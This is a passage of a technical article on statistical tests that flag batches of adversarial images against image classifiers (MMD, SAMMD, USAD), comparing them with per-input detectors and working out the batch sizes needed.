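For a large family of kernels, called characteristic kernels, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is one of them, so with unlimited data its MMD would reveal any difference. With limited data, the choice of kernel matters a great deal. If w is tiny, every pair of images has a similarity near 0, and if it is huge, every pair has a similarity near 1. In both cases, real differences are hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

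The permutation test adds little computation. Two groups of 50 together contain 4,950 pairs, and the program computes the similarity of each pair once. A reshuffle only changes which similarities go into which average.

### From pixels to classifier features

The early results looked good. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs. They set α at 5% and estimated the threshold from 10,000 resamples. They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), benign and malicious Android apps (DREBIN), and blood-serum measurements from cancer patients and healthy people (MicroRNA). They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if all 200 repetitions raised an alarm.

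| Data | One-step gradient attack | Attack on a few chosen features | Attack on a support vector machine | Attack on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Serum samples | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

Each number is the size of the smallest batch of purely adversarial inputs that met this standard. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at α = 5%. Running a separate test for each class of input reduced some of the batch sizes, for example from 50 to 10 for the one-step attack on the Android data.

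Several of these attacks were easy to detect. The one-step attack on digits could change each pixel by more than a quarter of the full brightness range. The Android features can only be 0 or 1, but both the one-step attack and the attack on the support vector machine produced values in between, which a simple check would catch. The subtlest attack, on the decision tree, changed one pixel per digit on average. In sets of 1,000 digits, the MMD between original and attacked images was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 that Grosse and colleagues measured between two sets of unaltered digits. Mirroring the digits, which is not an attack, raised the MMD to 0.306.

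In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) soon defeated the MMD test with a stronger attack of their own, which searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err. After confirming that the test accepted clean images, they found that it also accepted a set of 100 adversarial ones, and even a set of 10,000 covering the whole CIFAR-10 test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples. The test failed only by missing attacks, so the result doesn't count against its false-alarm guarantee.

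In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10, then changed the kernel, how it is tuned and how the test is calibrated. They called the resulting test SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD).

Their kernel looks at the image through the classifier under attack. It has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) s(x, y) + ε₀] q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. An adversarial photograph of a cat has nearly the same pixels as the original, but its features differ greatly, since they are what the classifier uses to choose a class. The factor q and the constant ε₀ keep the kernel characteristic, so that MMD still cannot be zero for two different distributions.

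Gao and colleagues choose ε₀ and the two kernel widths by maximising MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample when the groups differ. For large groups, power depends mainly on this ratio. Training the kernel on the tested inputs would break the false-alarm guarantee, so they tune on one part of the data and test on the other. The operator therefore needs extra queries for tuning. In their main experiments, they tuned on 500 images from each group. On all six attacks, the new test had the highest power of those they compared when batches contained 500 adversarial images.

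Another attack was designed to fool the classifier while keeping the test statistic low. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected them. The attack had to target a version of the test with fixed settings, because the real test retunes its kernel for each new set of queries.

The change to the calibration is less convincing. Adversarial examples may depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes four versions of each photograph. Gao and colleagues compared groups of such images with each other and found that an ordinary MMD test rejected equality more than 5% of the time. Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, does not reshuffle the inputs. It multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that follow

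W_t = e^(−1/l) W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) ε_t,

where the ε_t are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Neighbouring multipliers have a correlation of e^(−1/l), so a large l imitates strong dependence between neighbouring inputs.

For an operator, though, a false alarm is an alarm on a clean batch, so it can result from dependence among clean inputs, as in the example of the street cameras, but not from dependence among adversarial images. The wild bootstrap could help when clean inputs are dependent, but its guarantee is approximate and improves as the groups grow, whereas the permutation guarantee is exact for groups of any size. Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l and chose 0.2, which brought the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. This value makes the correlation between neighbouring multipliers e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so the procedure allows for almost no dependence.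 The measured false-alarm rates of 5.3% on photographs of house numbers and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are therefore good evidence only that the test controls false alarms on independent clean images.

The same experiments included two MMD tests built on well-known per-input scores, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance. Both had false alarm rates far above 5% on clean images. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the scores' sensitivity to any small change. But sensitivity alone cannot raise a permutation test's false alarm rate above its limit, because the same score is applied to both groups of clean images. A likelier cause is a step that treated the two groups differently, such as fitting the score on one of them, or an approximate threshold.

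### USAD: testing for spread and instability

SAMMD still needs fairly large batches. In USAD, published in June 2026, Zhou and colleagues argue that no choice of kernel will fully solve this problem. MMD compares the centres of two groups, but an attack can barely move the centre of the classifier's features while changing how widely they scatter. With a characteristic kernel, such a change does affect MMD, but noise easily hides the effect in a small batch. When Zhou and colleagues plotted batches of clean and adversarial images, the adversarial batches had clearly higher variance, yet their MMD values largely overlapped with those of the clean batches. Their test replaces MMD with two other statistics.

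**Variance discrepancy** compares the spread of the two groups. The spread V of a group is the average similarity of an input to itself minus the average similarity between different inputs. For a Gaussian kernel, the first part is always 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity within the group. A tight cluster has a V near 0 and a scattered one has a higher value. The statistic is the squared difference,

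VD = (V_reference − V_query)².

Because the difference is squared, VD increases whether the queries are more tightly clustered than clean images or more scattered. For the seven scores, V is 0.119 in the reference group and 0.075 among the queries, so VD is only 0.002. It is this small because VD measures only differences in tightness, and the two groups are about equally tight even though they are far apart.

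**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** (PCD) measures how stable the classifier's features are. Many attacks stop soon after they push an image across the boundary between two classes, which leaves it where small changes have large effects. For each image, the program makes 200 noisy copies, with noise of about one step on the 255-step brightness scale, and runs them through the classifier. It then computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, which records how strongly each feature varies under the noise and which features vary together. PCD is the MMD formula applied to these matrices, with a kernel that measures how similar two matrices are.

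In a small simulation by Zhou and colleagues, VD responded to how spread out the queries were, and PCD responded to how close they were to the decision boundary. The simulation used a classifier that separates points on a plane with a straight line. When they increased the spread of the queries from 0.05 to 0.40 without moving them closer to the line, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the queries from a distance of 0.50 to 0.02 and kept the spread constant, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003. They also examined four real attacks on CIFAR-10, and VD more often caught those that changed the spread more, which fits the simulation's result for spread.

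USAD combines the two numbers into one. Write v for the pair (VD, PCD). The combined statistic is

T = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is a two-by-two covariance matrix. To estimate it, the program repeatedly draws two separate groups of clean images, computes VD and PCD between them, and records how the two values vary and how far they rise and fall together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ puts both statistics on a common scale and avoids counting the same evidence twice when they are correlated. A permutation test then turns T into a verdict, with Σ held fixed through all the reshuffles.

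The benefit of combining VD and PCD depends on the attack. Against a weak PGD attack on CIFAR-10, limited to changes of one brightness level, USAD had a power of 79.7%, compared with 76.9% for VD alone and 75.2% for an equally weighted sum of VD and PCD. PCD mattered more against the one-step attack on ImageNet photographs. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels, VD detected 51.6% of batches, PCD 93.1% and USAD 96.6%.

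Adding more statistics can also reduce a test's power. USAD does not cover attacks that move the centre of the features but leave their spread and stability unchanged, which is a reason to add MMD as a third component. When Zhou and colleagues did this, power against the weak PGD attack fell from 76.9% to 61.1%, because MMD added more noise than signal in that setting.

### What USAD's theorem covers

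Theorem 1 in the USAD paper states that if the query batch is clean, a permutation test at level α based on VD, PCD or their combination flags it with probability at most α. This is the general permutation argument given above, which isn't specific to USAD's statistics. The theorem doesn't cover the test's power to detect attacks. Separate results show that power approaches 100% as the reference set and the batch grow in proportion, provided that the attack changes the spread or the covariance matrices.

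The proof for the combined statistic requires the matrix Σ to be estimated from clean images that are independent of both tested groups, but the paper's description of the method draws those images from the reference set. The reference images then influence the weighting and the queries do not, so the real division is not interchangeable with the reshuffled ones, and the theorem does not strictly apply. The effect is probably small, because Σ only sets the relative weight of two numbers. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping a third group of clean images for estimating Σ. The same applies to anything else tuned on clean data, such as the width of a kernel.

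### Measured false alarms and running times

Zhou and colleagues ran each test on 1,000 clean batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images at α = 5%. They timed the tests separately, with 50 reference images and 50 queries.

| Test | False-alarm rate on clean batches | Seconds per test, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per test, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 4.0% | 0.024 | 0.097 |
| VD | 6.0% | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| PCD | 5.6% | 0.117 | 0.759 |
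| USAD | 3.8% | 0.132 | 0.772 |

With 1,000 batches and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so all four results are compatible with the limit. In another experiment on 500 clean batches, USAD's rate was 4.4%. PCD's rate stayed between 5.0% and 6.1% with batches of only ten images.

The same study shows that a valid test can be almost useless. Zhou and colleagues prepared batches of 1,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, and compared them with 100 reference images. SAMMD and two tests that combine several MMD kernels flagged between 3.8% and 5.6% of these batches, about the rate expected if every image had been clean. USAD flagged 96% of them. All four tests had acceptable false-alarm rates, so an operator who checked only those rates would not have noticed that three of the tests were failing to detect the adversarial images.

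USAD's running time comes mostly from PCD. With 200 noisy copies of each image, a test with 50 reference images and 50 queries sends 20,000 images through the classifier. The program can process the reference images in advance, which Zhou and colleagues expect to at least halve the time. Using fewer copies also saves time. When they timed the whole process with 100 reference images and ten queries, PCD took 0.64 seconds with 200 copies and 0.37 seconds with 100, with power at 50% in both cases. With 50 copies it took 0.24 seconds, but power fell to 35%.

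The table's time for SAMMD excludes kernel tuning. With tuning included, Gao and colleagues reported an average of 12.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for MMD with an untuned Gaussian kernel. VD needs no tuning on the queries and no noisy copies, so it requires the least computation of the four tests. All four need access to the classifier's internal features, so they suit a company that runs its own model better than a customer who sees only the model's outputs.

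## Choosing between an alarm per input and an alarm per batch

The false-alarm guarantees of a permutation test for batches and a conformal p-value for single inputs rest on the same argument. Researchers who develop batch tests still present false-alarm control as what distinguishes those tests.

### The case for batches

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, describe a defence that screens images in batches with an MMD test. They give false-alarm control as a main benefit of testing in batches and set their own false-alarm limit at 5%. They also argue, citing a theorem by Fang and colleagues (discussed below), that per-input detection can work perfectly only if there is a gap between the regions that normal and abnormal inputs occupy. Adversarial examples, they say, leave no such gap, which makes perfect per-input detection "generally difficult".

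Zhou and colleagues left per-input detectors out of their main comparison with USAD because such detectors "do not provide explicit Type-I error control". In their view, a batch test gives up detail about single inputs in return for false-alarm control and reliable detection. They don't want it to replace per-input detectors, which they say can search a flagged batch for the adversarial input. Feng Liu of the University of Melbourne is an author of both papers and of the one with the theorem, so these opinions are not independent.

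The remark about Type I errors accurately describes the detectors that Zhou and colleagues name, as published, but an operator can calibrate them, as Wan and Yang did with a detector derived from local intrinsic dimensionality. Any evidence that per-input detection has a deeper problem with false alarms would have to come from the theorem.

### What the overlap theorem rules out

The theorem appears in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) by Fang, Li and colleagues. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to an animal classifier. The detector must also classify normal inputs correctly.

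Write R_in(h) for the average loss of a rule h on normal inputs and R_out(h) for its average loss on abnormal ones. If a share π of all inputs is abnormal, the rule's total risk is

R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h).

Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on normal inputs, gets ever closer to the lowest risk that any available rule can achieve. It must do so at a rate that holds for every case in a given family. Their Theorem 3 states that detection is not learnable under these conditions:

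- Whenever the family includes a pair of normal and abnormal distributions, it also includes that pair with every share π from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
- In at least one pair, the distributions overlap, meaning that both have positive density on a region of non-zero size.
- For that pair, some available rule has a loss of zero, or as close to zero as one likes, on normal inputs. Some rule, possibly a different one, does the same on abnormal inputs.

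The proof relies on the algorithm never receiving an abnormal input, which means the rule it produces cannot depend on π. The expected risk of that rule, plotted against π, is therefore a straight line. If it could approach the lowest possible risk at every π, the lowest possible risk would also form a straight line. By the third condition, this line would start and end at zero, so it would be zero throughout. But every rule makes some errors in the region of overlap when both kinds of input occur there, so the lowest possible risk is above zero for every π between the two ends.

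Suppose clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If half of all inputs are attacks, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors. If 1% are attacks, the best threshold is about 5.1. Someone who sees only clean inputs can't tell which threshold to use.

An operator with a false-alarm limit does not face this problem. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% in both situations, even though the two curves overlap everywhere. Because of the overlap, it misses some attacks. None of the paper's theorems concerns holding the false-alarm rate at a chosen value. Overlap alone cannot prevent that, since a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms however much the curves overlap.

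Zhang and colleagues also simplify the result when they describe it as a requirement for a gap. In Theorem 5, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable even without overlap if, for every input, at least one available rule rejects it, the set of rules has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), and there is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept as normal. Overlap makes detection unlearnable when there is only one normal class and the rules come from standard neural networks, but with several classes, Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some cases with overlap.

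In later work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC (*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*). Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice (*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*). They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case.

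For adversarial examples, the overlap between the distributions of clean images and successful attacks may be small anyway. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attack never changes an image's true class. Under that assumption, a detector given the true class of every image could catch every successful attack by flagging exactly the images that the classifier gets wrong. Its false-alarm rate would be the classifier's ordinary error rate, which was 7.51% for the ResNet-110 that Yun and colleagues attacked, so the two distributions can't overlap by more than that. Per-input detection is hard in practice because real detectors aren't given the true class.

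Overlap also affects batches. If some inputs could be either clean or adversarial, then so could a batch made up entirely of such inputs, so a batch test can make errors rarer but can't eliminate them.

### What a batch adds

In the earlier example with two bell curves, attacks raise the score by one standard deviation. A per-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 26% of these attacks, and one with a 0.1% rate catches about 2%. More traffic does not change these figures as long as the detector judges each input separately. The chance of at least one alarm grows with the number of inputs, even if all of them are clean.

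A score that is nearly useless on single inputs can work very well when averaged over a batch. The average of m independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 1/√m. If every input in the batch is an attack, the average still shifts by 1, which is √m of its standard deviations. With ten attacks, a test on the average has a power of 94% at α = 5% and 53% at α = 0.1%. With 50, the power is above 99.9% at both levels.

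Zhou and colleagues found this advantage against an adaptive attack when they compared USAD with PFD, the per-input detector based on perturbation forgery. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack with an added objective of evading whichever detector was in use. PFD caught none of the adversarial images, while USAD flagged 44.8% of the batches, each made up of 50 adversarial images.

One rate is per input and the other is per batch, but they can be roughly converted. A per-input detector that caught only 1.2% of these images would raise at least one alarm in about 45% of the batches, and PFD did worse than that. However, Zhou and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for PFD in this comparison, and PFD might have caught some of the images with a lower threshold.

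### Counting alarms

An operator who already has a per-input detector can get a batch test by counting its alarms. Suppose the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the operator flags a batch of 50 if it contains six or more alarms. With independent clean inputs, the number of alarms follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of six or more is

1 − Σ C(50, j) 0.05^j 0.95^(50 − j), summed over j = 0, …, 5,

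which is 3.8%. A cut-off of five alarms would give 10.4%, so six is the lowest that respects a 5% limit. If five of the 50 inputs are attacks and the detector catches each with probability one half, the rule flags the batch about 33% of the time.

The counting rule's 3.8% false-alarm rate assumes that the detector's true rate is 5%. If the true rate is 6%, which can easily happen with a modest calibration set, the counting rule's rate rises to 7.8%. The operator can avoid this by also running the detector on a reference set and using the number of alarms in the query batch as the statistic in a permutation test. The limit on the batch false-alarm rate then holds whatever the detector's true rate is, provided that the pooled reference and query inputs are exchangeable and the detector's threshold comes from separate data.

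Instead of counting alarms, an operator can turn a strict per-input detector into a batch test by treating any alarm as an alarm for the whole batch. With a per-input false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a clean batch of 50 triggers an alarm about 5% of the time. Which rule has the most power depends on how many attacks the batch contains and how much each one raises the score.

| Attacks in a batch of 50 | Any alarm at 0.1% per input | Six or more alarms at 5% per input | Average score |
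|---|---|---|---|
| None (false-alarm rate) | 5% | 3.8% | 5% |
| 50, each raising the score by 1 standard deviation | 61% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 5, each raising it by 1 | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| 5, each raising it by 2 | 55% | 47% | 41% |
| 1, raising it by 4 | 83% | 10% | 14% |

These figures assume independent bell-curve scores. Pooling scores works best when many inputs each carry a little evidence. When one input carries nearly all of it, the other 49 mostly add noise, and the strict per-input detector does far better. That detector also shows which input raised the alarm.

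### How many clean inputs come under suspicion

At the same α, a batch test raises far fewer false alarms than a per-input detector, but each one puts m clean inputs under suspicion. If N clean inputs arrive, the per-input detector wrongly flags αN of them on average. The batch test wrongly flags a share α of the N/m batches, so the expected number of clean inputs under suspicion is

α × (N/m) × m = αN,

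the same as for the per-input detector. (If the true rates are below α, both figures fall accordingly.)

Both methods put the same number of clean inputs under suspicion on average, but the batch test does so in groups. For 1,000 clean inputs at α = 5%, the per-input detector flags about 50, give or take seven. With batches of 50, there is a 36% chance that no batch raises a false alarm, and otherwise at least 50 clean inputs come under suspicion at once. The batch test saves work if each alarm triggers a single action, such as slowing down traffic from one source, because it raises far fewer false alarms, but it doesn't reduce the work on average if an analyst has to inspect every suspect input.

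Using equal α is also only one fair way to compare tests. In the table above, the strict per-input detector and the average-score test have the same false-alarm rate per batch. But out of 1,000 clean inputs, about one comes under suspicion with the strict detector and 50 with the average-score test.

When a batch contains both attacks and clean inputs, even a correct alarm flags the clean inputs too. In a batch of 50 with five attacks, the batch test flags all 45 clean inputs, while a per-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two of them. Zhang and colleagues recognise this loss of clean inputs as a limitation of batch tests.

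### Robust detection and robust classification

Another reason Zhou and colleagues give for preferring batches is that detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The result comes from Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, and concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. Tramèr calls such a classifier robust on a clean image, up to a distance ε, if it labels the image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Rejecting the clean image is a false alarm and counts as a failure under this definition.

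From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to half the distance, ε/2. Given an image that an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

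Suppose the system is robust on the clean original and the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must succeed, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of the altered one, so it is within ε of the original. Because the system accepts it, the definition of robustness implies that the system labels it correctly.

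This classifier is impractical because, for a deep network, searching all the nearby images for an accepted one is an intractable optimisation problem. The theorem therefore shows that the classifier would need no more training data than the detector, but not that a fast robust detector would give a fast robust classifier. Tramèr considers the result about data significant because a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on adversarial images already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but far less on new images.

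Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. The sum of a detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate is an upper limit on the system's robust error. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed figures implied a classifier much more robust than the best known at the time. The figures for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 10 brightness levels, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Tramèr says the main reason for the implausible claims is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to evade them.

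A converse theorem turns a classifier that is robust within distance ε/2 into a detector that is robust within distance ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. This can cause many false alarms, because the detector also rejects clean images close to a boundary between classes. One classifier that Tramèr cites provably labels 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any change of up to 4 brightness levels. The detector built from it would handle at least 39% of images correctly under changes of up to 8 levels, but it could reject or mislabel as many as 61% of clean images.

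An operator can still set a false-alarm rate. The theorem limits false alarms and misses together, against the worst possible attack, so a detector with 5% false alarms that misses most adaptive attacks is consistent with it.

Batch tests escape the theorem only in part. The construction needs a verdict on each image that the search tries, and a batch test doesn't give one. For example, the test on 50 average scores has nearly perfect power, although the underlying score is a poor per-input detector. But Tramèr's proof works for any measure of distance, so it also applies if we treat a whole batch as one large input and measure distance by the largest change to any image in it. If a system accepted clean batches, labelled all their images correctly, and flagged every altered batch with even one wrong label, the same search would turn it into a classifier for whole batches, robust at half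 the distance. Catching a single well-hidden attack in a batch is therefore no easier in this sense than detecting it alone. Batch tests avoid this difficulty by reliably detecting only attacks that leave enough evidence across the batch.

### When each unit works better

A per-input detector can stop an attack before the system acts on it, but a batch test has to wait for the batch to fill. Zhang and colleagues suggest queues of about 50 inputs, which take five seconds to fill at ten inputs a second and 50 minutes at one a minute. They propose smaller batches when traffic is slow, though this makes the test less reliable. If the system answers each input as it arrives, the alarm may come after the damage, and if it holds its answers until the batch is tested, every user waits. Delay matters much less when an operator is screening data before training a model, a use that Zhang's and Zhou's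 groups both recommend.

If one forged document or altered road sign can do serious harm, the operator needs a decision on each input. A batch test may miss a single adversarial input among 49 clean ones, as the last row of the table shows. Batch tests suit attacks that do harm only through repetition, such as a campaign of many queries that each look almost normal.

With traffic of a million clean inputs a day and α = 0.1%, a per-input detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and a test on batches of 50 raises about 20. A small team might manage 20 investigations a day if it does not have to inspect every input in the flagged batches.

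To block an adversarial input, the operator needs to know which input in the batch it is. Zhou and colleagues show how to split the USAD statistics into contributions from each query and rank the queries by them, but the false-alarm guarantee still covers only the batch as a whole. An operator who only needs to know which account to investigate can avoid this problem by giving each account its own batch. The reference data must then be grouped by account too, because inputs from one account tend to resemble each other.

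An operator can also run both kinds of detector on the same traffic and split the permitted false-alarm rate between them. For batches of 50 and a limit of 5% per batch, the per-input detector could run at a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per input, which adds up to at most 2.5% per batch and leaves 2.5% for the average-score test. If scores follow the bell curves, this combination catches the single strong attack in the table at least 76% of the time and the batch of 50 weak ones more than 99.9% of the time.

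## Choosing the batch size

Fifty inputs is a common batch size. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for an MMD test. Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues (*Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest Invehicle Network Intrusion*, 2022) reported confident detection with 50 and 100 inputs when testing messages from a car's internal network. Zhang and colleagues suggest queues of about 50, and Zhou and colleagues use 50 in most of their experiments. But a batch size that works when every input is adversarial can be far too small when only a few are.

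### How many inputs an average needs

The simplest batch test compares a batch's average score with the known mean for clean inputs. Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an attack raises an input's score by d standard deviations, and a share η of the batch is adversarial. If the scores are independent, the required batch size follows in three steps.

- In a clean batch, the average of m scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m. The test flags the batch if the average exceeds z_α/√m, where z_α is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α (1.64 for 5%, 3.09 for 0.1%).
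- In an attacked batch, the average has the same standard deviation but a mean of ηd, because only a share η of the scores moved.
- For a given power, that mean must lie z_power standard deviations above the threshold, where z_power is 1.28 for a power of 90%. This gives ηd = (z_α + z_power)/√m.

Solving for m gives

m = ((z_α + z_power) / (ηd))².

The table shows the batch sizes needed for a power of 90% when each attack raises the score by one standard deviation.

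| Contamination fraction | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| 50% | 35 | 53 | 77 |
| 20% | 215 | 326 | 478 |
| 10% | about 860 | about 1,300 | about 1,900 |
| 1% | about 86,000 | about 130,000 | about 190,000 |

The required batch size depends much less on the significance level than on the fraction of adversarial inputs in the batch. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.1% cuts false alarms fiftyfold and slightly more than doubles the required batch size, while a drop in the adversarial fraction from 10% to 1% makes it a hundred times larger.

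The number of attacks needed also rises as contamination falls. Nine are enough if the batch contains nothing else, but the test needs about 86 at 10% contamination and about 860 at 1%, because every clean input adds noise to the average but no evidence. For a fixed batch size, the formula gives the smallest contamination that the test can detect with 90% power at α = 5%, which is about 41% for a batch of 50, 29% for 100 and 9% for 1,000.

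The shift d affects the required batch size in the same way as the contamination fraction. A score that separates attacks from clean inputs by two standard deviations instead of one needs a quarter as many inputs, so improving the score may be easier than collecting larger batches. Dependence between inputs increases the number needed. The formula counts 50 near-identical video frames as 50 inputs, but they provide little more evidence than one.

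### The reference set limits what a larger batch can do

Operators rarely know the clean mean exactly, so they estimate it from a reference set of n inputs. The difference between the two group averages then has a variance of 1/n + 1/m, which equals 1/N for

N = nm / (n + m).

This N is the effective sample size, and it replaces m in the formula. It is always smaller than the size of either group, so with 100 reference inputs it stays below 100 however large the batch is. Raising m from 50 to 1,000, for example, raises N only from 33 to 91.

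A reference set of 500 therefore cannot reach the table's figure of about 860 inputs for 10% contamination, however many queries arrive. The operator would need about 6,000 queries with 1,000 reference inputs, about 1,500 with 2,000, and about 940 with 10,000. If the reference set and the query batch are the same size, each needs about 1,700 inputs.

The 5% limit is only an average over reference sets, and combining a large batch with a small reference set also concentrates the false alarms in a few of those sets. With 100 reference inputs and batches of 1,000, about 4% of reference sets have an average so low that the test flags more than half of all clean batches, while most sets produce almost no false alarms. With batches of 50, only about 0.2% of reference sets cause that many false alarms. Drawing a fresh reference sample from a large clean pool for each test reduces the problem.

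Zhou and colleagues derive a similar rule for the two statistics in USAD, which compare how widely the classifier's features spread (VD) and how they vary under small random noise (PCD). If β is the largest acceptable probability of missing an attacked batch, it is enough that

N η² Δ² ≥ C (log(1/α) + log(1/β)),

where Δ measures how much clean and adversarial inputs differ on the statistic and C is an unspecified constant. They present the result as informal, with a sketch of the proof.

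Halving the share of adversarial inputs in a batch quadruples the effective sample size needed to keep the same power. The reason is clearest for PCD, which measures the distance between the centres of two groups. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, the batch's centre is ηΔ from the clean centre, where Δ is the distance between the clean and adversarial centres. Random variation in the estimated distance is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the effective sample size. Halving η halves the distance, so the random variation must also halve, which requires four times the effective sample.

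For VD, Δ itself depends on the contamination. Mixing two separate clusters creates spread even if each cluster is tight, and Zhou and colleagues' calculation gives

Δ = |V_clean − V_attack − (1 − η) MMD²|,

where V is the spread of each kind of input and MMD² is the squared distance between their centres. If the attack increases the spread, both effects push in the same direction, and Δ grows as the attack becomes more diluted. This partly offsets the loss from a smaller η. If the attack tightens the features instead, the two effects can cancel.

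The earlier example with seven scores shows how this can happen. The reference scores had a spread of 0.119, the query scores had a spread of 0.075, and MMD² was 1.15. In a large batch where half the inputs scored like the reference and half like the queries, the spread would be 0.385, easy to distinguish from 0.119. If 96% of the inputs scored like the queries, the spread would match the reference's 0.119, and VD could not detect the attack at any batch size.

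An operator can't calculate a batch size for USAD from this rule alone, because the constant is unknown. But the operator can mix clean inputs and known attacks in fixed proportions, measure the power at one batch size, and then use the rule, with N and η, to estimate the power at other sizes.

### Power when every input is an attack

Zhou and colleagues measured power for batches of 10 to 50 images, all adversarial. They used PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed pixel values by at most 4 brightness levels, and included only images that fooled the classifier, a ResNet-18. Each power estimate comes from 1,000 tests at α = 5%, with 100 reshuffles per test. The comparison included SAMMD, which uses one MMD kernel, and three tests that combine several kernels: MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL.

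| Test | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 40 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 83.2% |
| MMDAgg | 34.2% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 81.6% | 91.2% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52.4% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

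The choice of statistic mattered more than the batch size in this experiment. VD and USAD detected every batch of ten images, while SAMMD missed about one batch in six even with 50 images per batch.

But ten images are not always enough, because weaker attacks leave less evidence. The next table gives USAD's power on batches of 50, again with every image adversarial. The basic iterative method is similar to PGD but has no random starting point.

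| Classifier and attack | 1 brightness level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, basic iterative method | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack | 81.0% | 84.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 21.7% | 81.3% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet, basic iterative method | 19.6% | 63.4% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, one-step attack | 13.5% | 31.2% | 96.6% |

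The ImageNet figures are less certain than 1,000 tests would suggest, because Zhou and colleagues drew all the attacked images for each setting from a pool of at most 500.

The batch size needed also depends on the classifier being protected. The ImageNet rows come from a ResNet-50. When Zhou and colleagues instead protected the vision transformer ViT-B-16, USAD detected every batch of 50 under all five attacks they tried, even when the attacks could change pixels by only one brightness level. For PGD at that strength, the power was 21.7% with the ResNet-50 and 100% with ViT-B-16. An operator therefore can't rely on a batch size from a published table without testing it on the model in use.

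Results can differ even between nominally identical experiments. SAMMD's power against PGD on batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images is 83.2% in the first table above, but 56.2% in another experiment by Zhou and colleagues with the same listed classifier, attack strength and batch size.

### Power when clean inputs dilute the attack

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 50 CIFAR-10 images but replaced some of the adversarial images with clean ones. They again used the PGD attack with a limit of 4 brightness levels.

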